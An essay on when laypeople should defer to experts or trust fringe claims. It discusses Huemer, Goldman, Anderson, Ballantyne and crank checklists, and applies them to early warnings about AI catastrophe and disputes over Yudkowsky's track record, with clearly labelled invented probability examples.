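Huemer (2005), in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, compared three ways an ordinary person could approach a controversial public question: adopt the view of most experts, suspend judgement, or assess the evidence and arguments themselves. He asked readers to imagine two measuring devices, one 80% accurate and the other 60%. Anyone who could use only one would choose the more accurate device, and Huemer saw no reason to choose differently when the less accurate one is your own judgement.

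He argued that if the experts agree, a person who thinks the question through will either agree with them and gain nothing, disagree and probably be wrong, or fail to decide and probably miss a truth they could have learned by asking. If the experts disagree, people with more knowledge and time have failed to settle the question, so an ordinary person should suspend judgement.

If the devices err independently and the two possible answers start out equally likely, using the weaker device as well as the better one changes how confident a person should be but never which answer they should choose. When the devices agree, their answer is 86% likely to be right. When they disagree, the better device's answer is still 73% likely to be right. Huemer accepted that extra information would help an ideal reasoner, but he feared that real people would give too much weight to their own impressions. In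 the example, someone who trusted the weaker device whenever the two disagreed would be right only 60% of the time, the same as if they had used the weaker device alone.

Huemer also described an undergraduate who has passed a course in critical thinking and studied ethics thoroughly. The student concludes that moral statements do not describe facts. Few professors would adopt this view just because the student had reached it. But if the student's method is too unreliable to persuade the professor, why should it persuade the student? Someone who has just read a convincing warning of disaster could similarly ask how much it would have changed their mind to hear that a friend of about the same ability had read it and been convinced.

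Huemer's argument depends on how much better experts are than ordinary people at judging the question, and he did not measure this. The figures of 80% and 60% only illustrate the reasoning.

### Letting an expert's judgement replace your own reasons

Hardwig and Huemer leave open what laypeople should do with the reasons they already have. On one view, laypeople should treat an expert's opinion as strong evidence and add it to the rest. On another, which philosophers call pre-emption, an authority's judgement should replace their own reasons. Linda Zagzebski defended pre-emption in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She held that deferring in this way is compatible with independence, because conscientious people demand it of themselves once they judge that they will do better by relying on the authority.

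Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defended a more limited version in a paper also called *Epistemic Authority*. When a layperson learns what an expert believes, they also learn that someone better qualified has probably already weighed the layperson's own evidence. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann compared this to seeing objects that look red and then hearing from a trustworthy colleague that a red light is shining on them. The way they look is no longer a reason to think they are red, and looking at them for longer won't help.

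If you adjust an expert's judgment using your own reasons, you can end up counting those reasons twice. Suppose a test result doubles the odds that a patient has a disease. The doctor has taken the result into account and put the probability at 10%. If the patient now doubles the doctor's odds because of the same test, they get 18%, which is too high because the 10% already included the result.

This is compatible with Yudkowsky's result, in which a full argument screens off the expert's authority, though it looks like the reverse. Yudkowsky's result concerns a reader who can assess the argument as well as the expert can. Grundmann's layperson lacks that ability, but has good reason to think that the expert has already assessed the same argument.

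Grundmann set three limits on pre-emption. Laypeople may keep using their own reasons if they have grounds to think that the expert has not seen some of their evidence, that the expert's judgement rests on matters outside the expert's field, or that the same evidence allows more than one rational answer. He considered such cases unusual, but with fringe risk claims, experts probably often haven't seen the evidence. Specialists who dismiss a warning after hearing one sentence about it have not weighed the argument behind it. A reader who knows this can still take the argument into account without counting it twice.

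Grundmann also conceded that in messy real cases, people may have only weak evidence that someone is an expert. The supposed expert's opinion then only partly replaces people's own reasons.

### When there is no clear authority

All of this advice requires an authority the layperson can identify. Hardwig conceded that people cannot rationally defer to experts if they do not know who the experts are and have no way of finding out. He thought this happened only sometimes, because a person can usually find someone better informed who will refer them to an expert. Huemer stipulated that many experts had published their opinions where anyone could read them. He accepted that people may have to think for themselves about important questions that nobody discusses publicly, such as decisions in their own lives.

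The Institute's warning fell between these cases, since people discussed it publicly but few specialists had assessed it. It was also unclear whether knowing how to build the AI systems of the day made someone an expert on machines far more capable than humans. Hardwig and Huemer therefore gave readers no reason to believe the warning or to treat it as refuted, so a reader who could not judge the argument would have had to keep their prior.

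Alexander had had the same difficulty with medicine. In the 2013 version of his essay, he described *Good Calories, Bad Calories*, a book that made a strong case that the medical establishment could be very wrong. He did not know whether to dismiss it as another Velikovsky or stop trusting the establishment, or how much of medicine he would have to give up if he did stop. He left this passage out of the repost.

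### Whether deference protects experts from correction

If laypeople must set aside everything they know about a subject once an expert has spoken, it is hard to see how they could ever notice the expert's mistakes. Grundmann discussed a version of this objection by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. She argued that pre-emption leaves people unable to reject even an obviously false statement from an authority, for example when a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. Lackey's *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021) added the danger of predatory experts, which seems especially serious for anyone who has agreed to ignore their own reasons.

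Grundmann replied that people may still use reasons from outside the expert's field. He also thought that a statement can seem absurd to a layperson and still be true. If a rope tied tightly around the Earth's equator is lengthened by 12 metres and raised evenly, most people guess that it will barely leave the ground, but it will be 1.9 metres up. The gap is 12 metres divided by 2π, and it would be the same for a football. The example supports Grundmann's point that a feeling of absurdity is a poor guide to truth. But anyone who remembers the formula for a circle's circumference can check the answer, and then no longer needs to take it on authority.

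His reply does not help with errors that only reasons from within the field could expose. Other experts have to find those, and they may not look. Willard (1990), in *Authority*, accepted that deferring to experts is presumptively rational but warned that it closes down debate.

Hardwig and Huemer each described cases in which laypeople might reasonably not defer to experts. Hardwig thought they could rationally refuse to defer if an expert was biased, dishonest, or giving in to pressure from colleagues. He added that such charges matter more when laypeople talk with experts than when experts talk with each other, because experts can test each other's arguments directly. Huemer thought people might do better on their own if the question was fairly easy and many experts had not seriously tried to answer it. But he insisted that experts' failings are relevant only if ordinary people are less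 prone to them.

Almost everyone with a fringe theory claims that the experts are biased or haven't looked, so the claim alone is very weak evidence. A reader could test it by checking whether any specialist had responded to the argument in detail and, if so, whether the response dealt with what the author had actually written.

### Who examines new claims

If every reader defers to specialists, and every specialist defers to other specialists, nobody examines a new claim. Huemer faced this problem with his own paper. Most philosophers recommended critical thinking, so a reader who followed his advice and deferred to them would have rejected his conclusion. He answered that he was writing for philosophers, who would have to judge his argument on its merits before anyone else could defer to them. Some experts have to do the same for any new claim, because until they do, there is no expert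 opinion to defer to.

At the end of his essay, Alexander conceded that he was glad some people never develop epistemic learned helplessness. He thought they were more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but also that they were "the only people who can figure out if something basic and unquestionable is wrong". They could then make the possibility well known enough for others to start considering it. He still thought epistemic learned helplessness was a useful safety valve most of the time.

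One commenter, who thought ordinary people already defer too much, was willing to accept more homeopaths and terrorists in exchange for a more rational population. Alexander replied that making the average person easier to persuade would produce many new terrorists and homeopaths for each person who came to think better than average. Neither had any data. They disagreed mainly about how common careful readers are, and whether people who think they are careful usually are.

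Someone who doubts their own judgement can still help get a claim examined, because they can study an argument without believing it. They can look for its weakest step, write down their objections, and ask a specialist about that step, while staying close to their prior. In the invented example, being convinced multiplies a lay reader's odds by only 1.5. Suppose that reader persuaded the specialists to read the argument. The odds would then rise 16-fold if the specialists endorsed it and fall by a factor of almost 5 if they did not.

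## Credentials, expert agreement and track record

People who want to defer to an expert must first identify one, which is hard when those who claim expertise disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether a novice could have good reason to trust one expert over a rival without becoming an expert too. Hardwig had described a layperson's trust in experts as blind. Goldman replied that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons can still have reasons to think one expert's case is better than the other's, and he discussed five kinds of evidence a novice might use.

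### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

A novice can begin with the experts' arguments. Many of the statements in them are esoteric, Goldman's word for statements whose truth a novice cannot check, but the novice can still watch how a debate goes. If one expert can answer all the evidence the other offers, and the other has no answers in return, the first probably knows more. But a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can give the same impression. With a fringe risk claim, there is often no debate to watch, and the arguments may be unanswered because nobody has read them.

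The novice can also find out how many other experts agree with each side, and how highly other experts rate the two rivals. Goldman counted degrees, accreditation and work experience as ratings, because an institution that certifies someone confirms that they have mastered the methods and know the propositions it considers fundamental. Credentials therefore offer little protection against a mistake that a whole profession shares. Goldman cited Robyn Dawes, who had argued that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials but very doubtful expertise. Someone who rejects a field's basic assumptions will also tend to lack its credentials, whether or not they are right.

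What each expert stands to gain is often easier to discover. Goldman cited a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. This doesn't show which group was closer to the truth, since companies may have funded mainly studies of their most promising drugs. Comparing interests helps less when both experts have something to gain. A bias that affects a whole field is especially hard for an outsider to see, for example if everyone in it exaggerates their results to attract funding.

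Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence. Today a novice cannot tell whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will know. A novice can therefore check an expert's old predictions, even ones that a novice could not have judged when they were made. If someone is repeatedly right about questions with many possible answers, such as which of thousands of medicines will help a patient, they are probably not guessing. The novice then has some reason to trust the people this expert trains or recommends.

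Novices can seldom obtain an expert's track record, which is the main weakness of relying on it. A juror, for instance, cannot look up how often an expert witness has been right. For an unprecedented disaster, no one has a record of successful predictions of the same kind, so a reader has to judge forecasters by their predictions about other things.

Goldman called his conclusion "a cause for neither elation nor gloom". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to his approach, was more pessimistic about whether novices facing conflicting experts can reliably get from doubt to a better justified judgement.

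### When a second expert adds something

Goldman showed that having more experts on one side of a dispute sometimes adds no evidence for that side. His example was a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers are no better evidence than the guru alone, even though each of them is right exactly as often as he is.

He proved this with Bayes' rule. Suppose that two experts, X and Y, both accept a claim. The likelihood ratio of their agreement is the ratio for X's belief multiplied by a second ratio:

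P(Y accepts it | X accepts it and it is true) ÷ P(Y accepts it | X accepts it and it is false)

For a follower, both of these probabilities are 100%, so the second ratio is 1 and the follower's agreement adds no evidence. Someone who agrees with X only 40% of the time also adds no evidence if they are no more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. Y's agreement is useful only if Y would sometimes have caught X's mistakes.

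Suppose X accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, which gives a ratio of 4. The table shows how far different kinds of agreement would move a reader who started at 1%. (The figures are invented.)

| Who accepts the claim | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| X alone | 4 | 4% |
| X and 1,000 followers | 4 | 4% |
| X and a colleague who examines X's reasons, and agrees with 90% of the true claims X accepts but only 45% of the false ones | 8 | 7% |
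| X and one independent expert as good as X | 16 | 14% |
| X and four independent experts as good as X | 1,024 | 91% |

Goldman described two ways for Y to be at least partly independent of X. Y might reach the same conclusion by a separate route, such as a different experiment. Or Y might start from X's reasons, think of objections X had missed, and accept the claim only after finding that the objections fail. He thought novices could often expect scientists to be critical of each other in this way. But he pointed out that people in the same field are commonly influenced by the same third person, even if they have never influenced each other.

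A small group can outweigh a large one. For example, two independent experts who accept a claim outweigh 1,001 people who reject it, if 1,000 of them are following the other one. Goldman would not tell a novice to believe creationists over evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists, because he thought creationists depended more on their leaders.

### Anderson's criteria for judging scientists

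The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson was more confident that ordinary people can judge experts well. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she asked laypeople to assess scientists' expertise, honesty and willingness to answer criticism, and then to find out whether the trustworthy ones agree. She argued that anyone with an ordinary education and web access could easily apply these criteria to global warming.

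Anderson ranked people's expertise by how close they are to the field. Laypeople are at the bottom, followed by people with science degrees in other subjects, and then people with doctorates in other subjects. Outsiders with doctorates rank higher if they have a relevant skill, as when a statistician checks the field's statistics. Above them are people who trained in the field, then active researchers who publish in its journals, and finally the people whose work the others build on. Signs of dishonesty include plagiarism, invented data, misrepresenting opponents, and money from people with a stake in the conclusion.

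A scientist who avoids peer review, refuses without good reason to share data, or repeats a claim without answering objections fails the test of responsibility. In Anderson's example, someone says that there are no fossils intermediate between species. A palaeontologist replies with a series of fossils running from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the first speaker just repeats the claim. A layperson who knows nothing about whales can see that this doesn't answer the objection. But the test doesn't identify people who answer objections badly. If the speaker had replied that two of the fossils were reptiles, a layperson could not have told that this was false.

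Anderson advised laypeople to suspend judgement until there is a consensus, and then to accept it even if a handful of scientists dissent. Laypeople can look for a consensus in surveys of experts, reviews of the literature and reports by bodies such as the US National Academy of Sciences.

Global warming was an unusually favourable test case because a large field had studied it for decades and other people had already surveyed that field. Laypeople who had to survey the literature themselves would need to know which journals matter and how to search them. They would also have to decide how many experts make a consensus, since Anderson gave no rule for this. A new danger may have no literature to survey, and a warning on a subject without its own journals will do badly on publication and peer review, however good the warning is.

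### How well people judge sources in practice

Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew asked 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates to evaluate unfamiliar websites. The historians and students tended to stay on a site and read it closely, and official-looking logos and web addresses often misled them. The fact-checkers glanced at a site, left it, and searched for what other people said about the organisation behind it. They reached better-supported conclusions in much less time.

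This is good evidence that an observer with limited time and expertise should check the source early, at least online. The historians were highly trained readers, yet their close reading worked less well than the fact-checkers' quick searches. The comparison was small, though, and the fact-checkers' method works only if outsiders have written something informative. If specialists have ignored a warning, a search may turn up only its supporters and people mocking it.

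Experts can also put too much weight on the source. In an experiment reported in 2022, Jürgen Huber and colleagues invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper co-written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior researcher. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the junior researcher's name.

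The paper was the same each time, so the names made the difference. Some influence might be reasonable, since reviewers cannot check everything and a laureate's unchecked steps may be more likely to be right. But anyone who then counts the laureate's prize and the reviewers' approval as separate evidence counts the prize twice. The effect also works against unknown authors. If reviewers reject an outsider's paper partly because they don't recognise the name, the rejection is weaker evidence against the paper than it seems.

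In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argued that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices. He had argued earlier that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements, or even than chance. If he is right, expertise helps least with questions on which experts seldom find out whether they were right, such as whether an unprecedented disaster will happen.

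### Who is the expert on a danger that no field studies

Goldman and Anderson both assumed that there is a field whose experts a novice could try to identify. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) considered experts who pass judgement in a field other than their own, whom he called epistemic trespassers. He defined an expert as someone with enough of the relevant evidence to answer a field's questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. Linus Pauling, for example, won a Nobel Prize in chemistry, then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested the claim and found no such effect.

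Trespassing is less obvious on what Ballantyne called hybridized questions, which take evidence or skills from more than one field. One example is what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period, which involves palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Another is whether AI could cause a catastrophe. The answer depends on how machines learn, but also on how quickly research can accelerate, what an agent with given goals would do, and how governments and companies would respond. An AI researcher in 2005 had expertise on only part of this question, so one who confidently dismissed the danger could have been trespassing as much as the people who warned of it.

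Ballantyne thought trespassers should usually either learn the other field or stop giving confident answers. When scientists claimed to have shown that free will is an illusion, the philosopher Al Mele learned enough of their science to assess the claim. Experts can also make conditional claims. An AI researcher might say that machines would soon surpass people if they could keep improving their own designs without running out of easy improvements. The researcher could then leave others to judge whether that condition holds.

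Many trespassers believe that their skills carry over to the new field. Ballantyne described a 1908 experiment, repeated in 1941, in which boys shot at an underwater target. Light bends at the surface, so the target was not where it seemed to be. The boys who had first heard this explained adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the target's depth. A principle can carry over to a slightly different task, but a new field is usually a much larger change. Psychological research also suggests that people who fail to transfer a skill often believe they have succeeded. Even a skill that carries over cannot make up for missing evidence. Anyone who trusted the Institute on AI because its members wrote well about rationality was assuming that the members' skill carried over to AI.

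Ballantyne objected to confident opinions on questions outside one's own field, but he thought it could be appropriate to investigate such questions. If nobody has all the relevant expertise, his argument gives everyone a reason to be less confident, including people who are sure there is no danger.

*Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a reply on the blog Noahpinion, asked who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. The obvious experts on a new danger are the people who study it full time, but most of them probably chose to do so because they already thought it serious. They would largely agree with each other whether or not the danger was real. AI researchers are a biased sample in the other direction, since few people would make a career of building something they expected to kill them. Better evidence comes from people who began studying the question without a strong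 view, or who changed their minds after studying it.

### What a doctorate shows

Critics of the Institute often pointed out that Yudkowsky had no PhD. In *Is That Your True Rejection?* (December 2008), he argued that this was probably not their real reason for disbelieving him. He thought that people heard his ideas about superintelligence, were reminded of science fiction or doomsday cults, rejected the ideas immediately, and only then looked for a justification. The same people did not bring up his missing degree when he wrote about rationality. He predicted that if he got a PhD, they would tell him to come back with tenure at a major university.

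Yudkowsky's example was Eric Drexler, who had proposed building things molecule by molecule. Critics asked Drexler for technical details or told him to get a PhD, so he spent six years working out the details and earned a PhD for the work. Yudkowsky had never heard of any of them changing their minds. A commenter replied that scientists ignored Drexler's book because it didn't answer the questions a chemist would ask, such as how anyone could make the structures it described. If so, the critics may have been sincere when they asked for details.

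Even if Yudkowsky was right about his critics' motives, his lack of a doctorate could still be evidence, because people can use a relevant fact as an excuse. Hanson commented that there need not be one true objection. He thought it could be relevant whether Yudkowsky had a PhD, whether people with PhDs had reviewed his claims, and what they had said. Hanson also advised Yudkowsky to focus less on persuading the average person than on persuading experts who could build on his work.

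Other commenters argued that a doctorate would improve Yudkowsky's ideas as well as his status. One wrote that it forces people to work on problems that a self-taught person would dismiss as trivial. Another wrote that a science student builds a detailed model, designs an experiment to test it, and nine times out of ten sees it fail, and that several such failures make people much less willing to extrapolate beyond their data. The same commenter thought readers accepted the posts on rationality more easily because they could test the advice themselves, which they couldn't do with predictions about superintelligence.

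A graduate student in computer vision disagreed. He spent most of his days writing software for a group of sociologists and had to do his serious reading in his own time. A commenter with a PhD had also learned most of what they knew outside the classroom and doubted that anyone could earn a doctorate without being able to teach themselves.

Yudkowsky needed to know whether a doctorate would make his ideas better, but the dispute also involved a separate question for his readers, who needed to know whether people with doctorates are right more often. For their purpose, it doesn't matter whether the training makes people careful or attracts people who already are.

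One commenter suggested that "come back when you have a PhD" might mean that by then he would have stopped believing it. Another pointed out that in that case, still believing it afterwards would be a stronger signal. Suppose 1,000 people hold theories that specialists reject, and ten of them are right. If doctoral training persuaded half of those ten and 90% of the others to give up their theories, five right and 99 wrong would remain. The share who are right would have risen from 1% to about 5%. This is a real gain, but most of the people with doctorates would still be wrong. (These numbers are invented too, and none of the commenters had data.)

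### Criticising an author's track record

In the 2020s, people argued at length about Yudkowsky's own record. In 2022, a critic who had read his old papers and mailing-list posts published a list of his claims that seemed wrong or overconfident, including his early belief that nanotechnology would probably kill everyone. The critic concluded that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk more weight than those of other established researchers.

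The critic openly described the examples on the list as cherry-picked, and later admitted that the post should have explained how they were chosen and done more to weigh them against Yudkowsky's many years of work on the subject. The critic was also willing to drop one example, but still thought the record showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. Some defenders compared the nanotechnology claim to a foolish school essay. The critic replied that very few young people decide that a new technology is about to kill everyone and then spend years of their careers trying to prevent it.

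Another researcher objected that anyone who does pioneering work will have a mixed record, and that people with clean records have often just never made a bold claim. The critic answered that a person can be the first to notice an important possibility and still give it the wrong probability. Being early may even be a sign of overconfidence, since people who need less evidence can reach a conclusion sooner. One could therefore consistently let Yudkowsky's record influence which dangers one looks into while giving little weight to his probability estimates.

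In 2023, a philosophy undergraduate went further and called Yudkowsky frequently and confidently wrong. The student's main examples were Yudkowsky's views on decision theory, animal consciousness and philosophical zombies, which are imaginary beings physically identical to people but without consciousness. Yudkowsky had written that people who think zombies are possible hold epiphenomenalism, the view that consciousness has no physical effects. The student pointed out that one can think zombies are possible without holding that view.

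A commenter with a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness agreed that Yudkowsky was far too confident but thought the attack was exaggerated. The commenter wrote that the mistake about zombies was subtle and that some serious philosophers had denied that animals are conscious. A colleague of Yudkowsky's had also co-written a defence of his approach to decision theory in a leading philosophy journal.

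Yudkowsky defended his description of zombies and declined to answer the rest of the student's post in detail. He argued that the student had been wrong on the first points, so readers should expect the remaining ones to be no better. This was itself a judgement from track record. He had taken the points in order, which was a sensible precaution against cherry-picking, but they were a very small sample, and the student did not accept that the main point was wrong.

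He also accused the student of breaking a basic rule by opening with personal attacks and giving the evidence afterwards. Zack Davis disputed this rule in a reply called *Contra Yudkowsky on Epistemic Conduct for Author Criticism*. The order in which a critic presents the evidence doesn't change how strong it is, and putting the conclusion first tells readers what the evidence is supposed to show, though an opening attack can prejudice them against what follows.

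### When errors on other subjects count

The more confident an author was in a claim that proves false, the stronger the evidence that the author is overconfident. Suppose a well-calibrated author gets 1% of their 99% confident claims wrong, and an overconfident author gets 30% of them wrong. If a reader picks one of an author's 99% confident claims at random, it is 30 times as likely to be false if the author is overconfident. A false claim made with only 60% confidence would be weak evidence, because even a well-calibrated author gets about 40% of those wrong.

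How the critic found the error also matters. If a critic searches through 100 claims that the author was 99% sure of and reports one that was false, the likelihood ratio falls from 30 to about 1.6, because even a well-calibrated person has a 63% chance of being wrong at least once in 100 such claims. As with the used-car seller, readers can choose the claims themselves or ask the critic how many claims they looked at.

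An error about philosophy may bear on a warning about AI, depending on what caused the error. If Yudkowsky misdescribed a view about zombies only because he hadn't read enough philosophy of mind, we can infer little from the mistake about his work on AI. If he did so because he tends to underestimate specialists, the mistake matters wherever his warning relies on his own account of what AI specialists have overlooked. It matters much less for steps that readers can check themselves.

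An old error counts for less if the author has corrected the habit behind it. In 2008 Yudkowsky publicly disowned his early AI designs, but a critic writing in 2022 thought it unclear whether he had learned to make less dramatic predictions. If the critic was right, readers should give less weight to Yudkowsky's claim that disaster is nearly certain. Their estimate of the risk should then move back towards what it was before they heard the claim, but not below it.

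### Expert opinion in 2026

By 2026, the warning about AI no longer came mainly from outsiders. In September of that year, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, wrote a paper on the risks of advanced AI with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. A reader could no longer dismiss the danger by saying that no qualified person took it seriously, though experts still disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was and how soon it might come.

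Goldman's point about independence also applies here. Some of these experts may have first read about the idea in work by the Institute or people it influenced. Their agreement still adds evidence if they looked for flaws in the arguments or relied on what they had seen in their own research, because then they might have rejected a false alarm.

A reader in 2005 had none of this. Experts in 2026 had seen two more decades of AI research, including systems that did not exist in 2005. Their opinion reflects that research, so it cannot show that the evidence available in 2005 was strong enough to justify believing the warning.

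People are also likely to look back at this warning because experts later took it up, which makes it a biased test of how to treat fringe warnings. Suppose a reader in 2005 faced 100 fringe warnings that they could not tell apart, and experts later supported three of them. The reader would have been right to give each one a 3% chance of winning that support, including the three that did. A fair test of a rule such as "take fringe warnings seriously" has to include all 100, because the rule looks excellent if one remembers only those three.

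## Crank checklists and how much they prove

Checking an author's credentials and track record takes time, and an outsider may have neither. A reader in a hurry can use a crank heuristic, a rule of thumb for trusting a claim less when its author shows traits common among people with worthless theories. Scientists and science writers have published lists of these traits since the 1950s, partly as a joke and partly because they faced more supposedly revolutionary theories than they could read.

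### Five checklists

The science writer Martin Gardner (1957) put isolation first in his list of crank traits in *Fads and Fallacies in the Name of Science*, first published in 1952. He wrote that cranks have no fruitful contact with other researchers, speak to organisations they founded themselves and publish in journals they edit. The second trait was a tendency to paranoia, which he thought showed in five ways. The crank considers himself a genius, regards his colleagues as blockheads, believes himself persecuted, attacks the greatest scientists and the best-established theories, and often writes in a jargon of his own.

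*A Measure for Crackpots* (Gruenberger, 1962), a RAND Corporation paper, tries to turn impressions of who is a crackpot into a score. Its 13 items include public verifiability, controlled experiments, humility and paranoia. Another is the "Fulton non sequitur", the inference that because people were wrong to laugh at the steamboat pioneer Robert Fulton, they must also be wrong to laugh at someone now. Gruenberger applied the list to recognised scientists, discredited crackpots, and advocates of extrasensory perception, whose status he considered still open to debate.

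The mathematical physicist John Baez also used points, less seriously, in *The Crackpot Index*. In the 1998 version, an author starts at −5 and gets 1 point for each statement widely agreed to be false, 3 for each logical inconsistency, 40 for comparing himself to Galileo, and 50 for claiming a revolutionary theory without any concrete testable predictions. NZ Skeptics had reprinted an early version in 1993. The philosopher Greg Restall (2003), in *A Crackpot Index*, thought it a pretty good measure and was pleased that inconsistency scored so few points compared with nearly everything else. An author would need 14 contradictions to outscore one comparison with Galileo. The index is therefore more useful for recognising how cranks sound than for measuring how bad a theory is.

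The physicist Sean Carroll made only three demands of outsiders in *The Alternative-Science Respectability Checklist* (2007), a post on his blog, Preposterous Universe. They should learn what the field already knows, confront the obvious objections, and present their discovery clearly enough that others can use it without them. Carroll's post inspired the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to write *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* (2008), which asked how to decide within ten minutes whether a claimed solution to a famous problem is worth reading. Aaronson admitted that the author's name plays some part in this decision, but he saw the danger of elitism and used only signs that a reader can find in the text.

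| Checklist | Items about the work | Items about the person or their manner |
|---|---|---|
| Gardner | Contradicted by all available evidence | Isolation, belief in one's own genius, contempt for colleagues, sense of persecution, private jargon |
| Gruenberger | Public verifiability, predictions, controlled experiments, simplicity | Humility, open-mindedness, paranoia, preoccupation with money |
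| Baez | False, empty or inconsistent statements, no testable predictions | Comparisons with Galileo, talk of conspiracies, words in capital letters |
| Carroll | Confronts objections, clear enough for others to use | Basic competence in the field |
| Aaronson | Conflicts with a known result, proves too much, contains no new idea | Typesetting, grand talk about philosophical implications |

Carroll and Aaronson both wanted to decide what to read, a more modest aim than deciding what is true. Carroll pointed out that scientists who gave every hypothesis equal attention would never do anything else. Aaronson warned that a paper can fail some of his tests and be right, or pass all ten and be wrong. The 2011 experimentalmath.info post *Quick tests for checking whether a new math result is plausible* also recommended such tests for an initial screen.

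### Which signs survive a reading

If Yudkowsky was right about screening off, some of these signs, most clearly grandiosity, stop mattering once a reader has checked the argument. When someone compares himself to Galileo, a reader has good reason to expect mistakes, but the comparison cannot invalidate a step the reader has checked. Gardner likewise wrote that neither novel views nor neurotic motives make someone a crank, and that the label rests on the technical criteria scientists use to evaluate theories.

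Checklist signs that concern the work itself mostly still count as evidence, because finding them is part of checking the argument. Carroll described a paper that claims to do away with dark matter but contradicts perturbation theory, one of cosmologists' standard tools. A cosmologist would look in the introduction for an explanation of why perturbation theory doesn't apply in this case and, finding none, would throw the paper away. The missing explanation is a gap in the argument regardless of who wrote the paper.

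However, some features of a text have nothing to do with its argument. Aaronson's first sign that a claimed mathematical breakthrough is wrong is that the authors don't use TeX, the typesetting program that most mathematicians use. He claimed that this test alone catches at least 60% of the wrong ones. A reader who has worked through the proof no longer needs to consider the typesetting.

An author's isolation is a fact about the author, but it also bears on the argument, because it means that no capable critic has looked for mistakes. A reader who has found none may have missed them, so isolation remains some reason for doubt even after a careful reading. It stops being one once good critics have gone through the argument, even if the author still works alone.

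The signs that still count after someone has read the paper are often ones a layperson cannot see. A reader who doesn't know an objection can't notice that a paper ignores it. Even experts can disagree about whether a sign is present. Aaronson's example of a real breakthrough was the proof that a computer can quickly tell whether a number is prime. A commenter thought the paper had no new idea, didn't build on earlier work and used techniques too weak for the problem, and so failed three of the ten tests. Aaronson replied that when he first read it he saw a big new idea, built on difficult earlier results in number theory. He called the test about weak techniques the slipperiest of the ten, but also the decisive one in many cases.

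An untrained reader can still apply a few of the tests. One is to check whether a paper's claims weaken between the abstract and the conclusion. Aaronson was suspicious of papers where a proof promised in the abstract had become "seems to work" by the end. Another test is to ask what the author expects to happen if the theory is wrong.

### Ten signs or one

Readers who find several signs in the same author can easily overestimate how much the signs prove. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 fringe warnings are sound, and that a certain sign is twice as common among the unsound ones. Finding that sign in a warning lowers the probability that the warning is sound from 1% to 0.5%. A reader who finds ten such signs might halve the odds ten times, dividing them by 1,024. That leaves a chance of about 1 in 100,000, which is so low that hardly anyone would read further.

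But suppose the ten signs are that the author has no doctorate, no university post, no journal articles, no citations, no conference talks, and so on. All ten could follow from the author working outside institutions. Say that 80% of the people behind unsound warnings work outside institutions, as do 40% of those behind sound ones, and that everyone outside shows all ten signs while nobody inside shows any. Then 792 of the 990 unsound warnings and 4 of the 10 sound ones come with all ten signs. The probability that such a warning is sound is 4 out of 796, or 0.5%, the same as after checking only one sign.

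Real signs are less uniform than this. If people outside institutions show each sign 90% of the time and people inside show it 10% of the time, one sign lowers the probability from 1% to 0.57%, and all ten together lower it to 0.50%. Each extra sign only makes the reader surer that the author is an outsider, and even complete certainty about that would do no more than halve the odds. (All these figures are invented.)

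Before counting a new sign, a reader should ask whether it would still separate sound warnings from unsound ones if every author were an outsider. Ignoring a well-known objection probably would, but self-publishing probably wouldn't, because outsiders with good arguments also have trouble getting into journals. One sign that passes this test can be stronger evidence than nine more that only show the author has no university post.

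Signs can also depend on each other because of the reader's reaction to the author. In a 2010 LessWrong post, *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, a graduate student in mathematics argued that people who find one of a speaker's claims incredible also think less of the speaker's other claims, and even of the cause the speaker supports. A reader put off in this way may tick "arrogant", "paranoid" and "obscure" because of one irritating paragraph.

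### Sound work that fails and unsound work that passes

Every checklist leads readers to reject some sound work, as Aaronson and Gardner both acknowledged. Aaronson named David Deutsch and Lov Grover, who had both written breakthrough papers without TeX, and the first commenter on his post added the topologist Cliff Taubes. Gardner listed more serious cases. Doctors resisted Ignaz Semmelweis when he insisted that they disinfect their hands before attending childbirth, and Robert Mayer, a physician whom Gardner described as psychotic, contributed a good deal to the law of conservation of energy.

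Gardner thought that such cases came mostly from a time when the sciences were young or poorly organised, and that the journals of his own day were, if anything, too willing to print odd ideas. He also defended a degree of "pig-headed orthodoxy", because it forces people with new theories to gather a lot of evidence before anyone takes them seriously. More recently, Gradowski described the same tension as a paradox in which scientists must discount fringe theories to protect what they already know, but also value them because some turn out to be innovations.

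In the example above, someone who rejected every warning from outside the institutions would discard 792 of the 990 unsound warnings and 4 of the 10 sound ones. Whether that rule is worth following depends on what the four sound warnings were about.

Checklists for physics and mathematics are likely to mislabel sound work as crank work more often when readers apply them to warnings of disaster. Baez gives his heaviest penalty to theories without concrete testable predictions, but people who warn of something unprecedented can seldom offer a prediction that anyone can test in time. They may also need new terms for a new danger. If sound warnings show these traits as often as unsound ones, Baez's points for these traits don't help readers tell the two apart.

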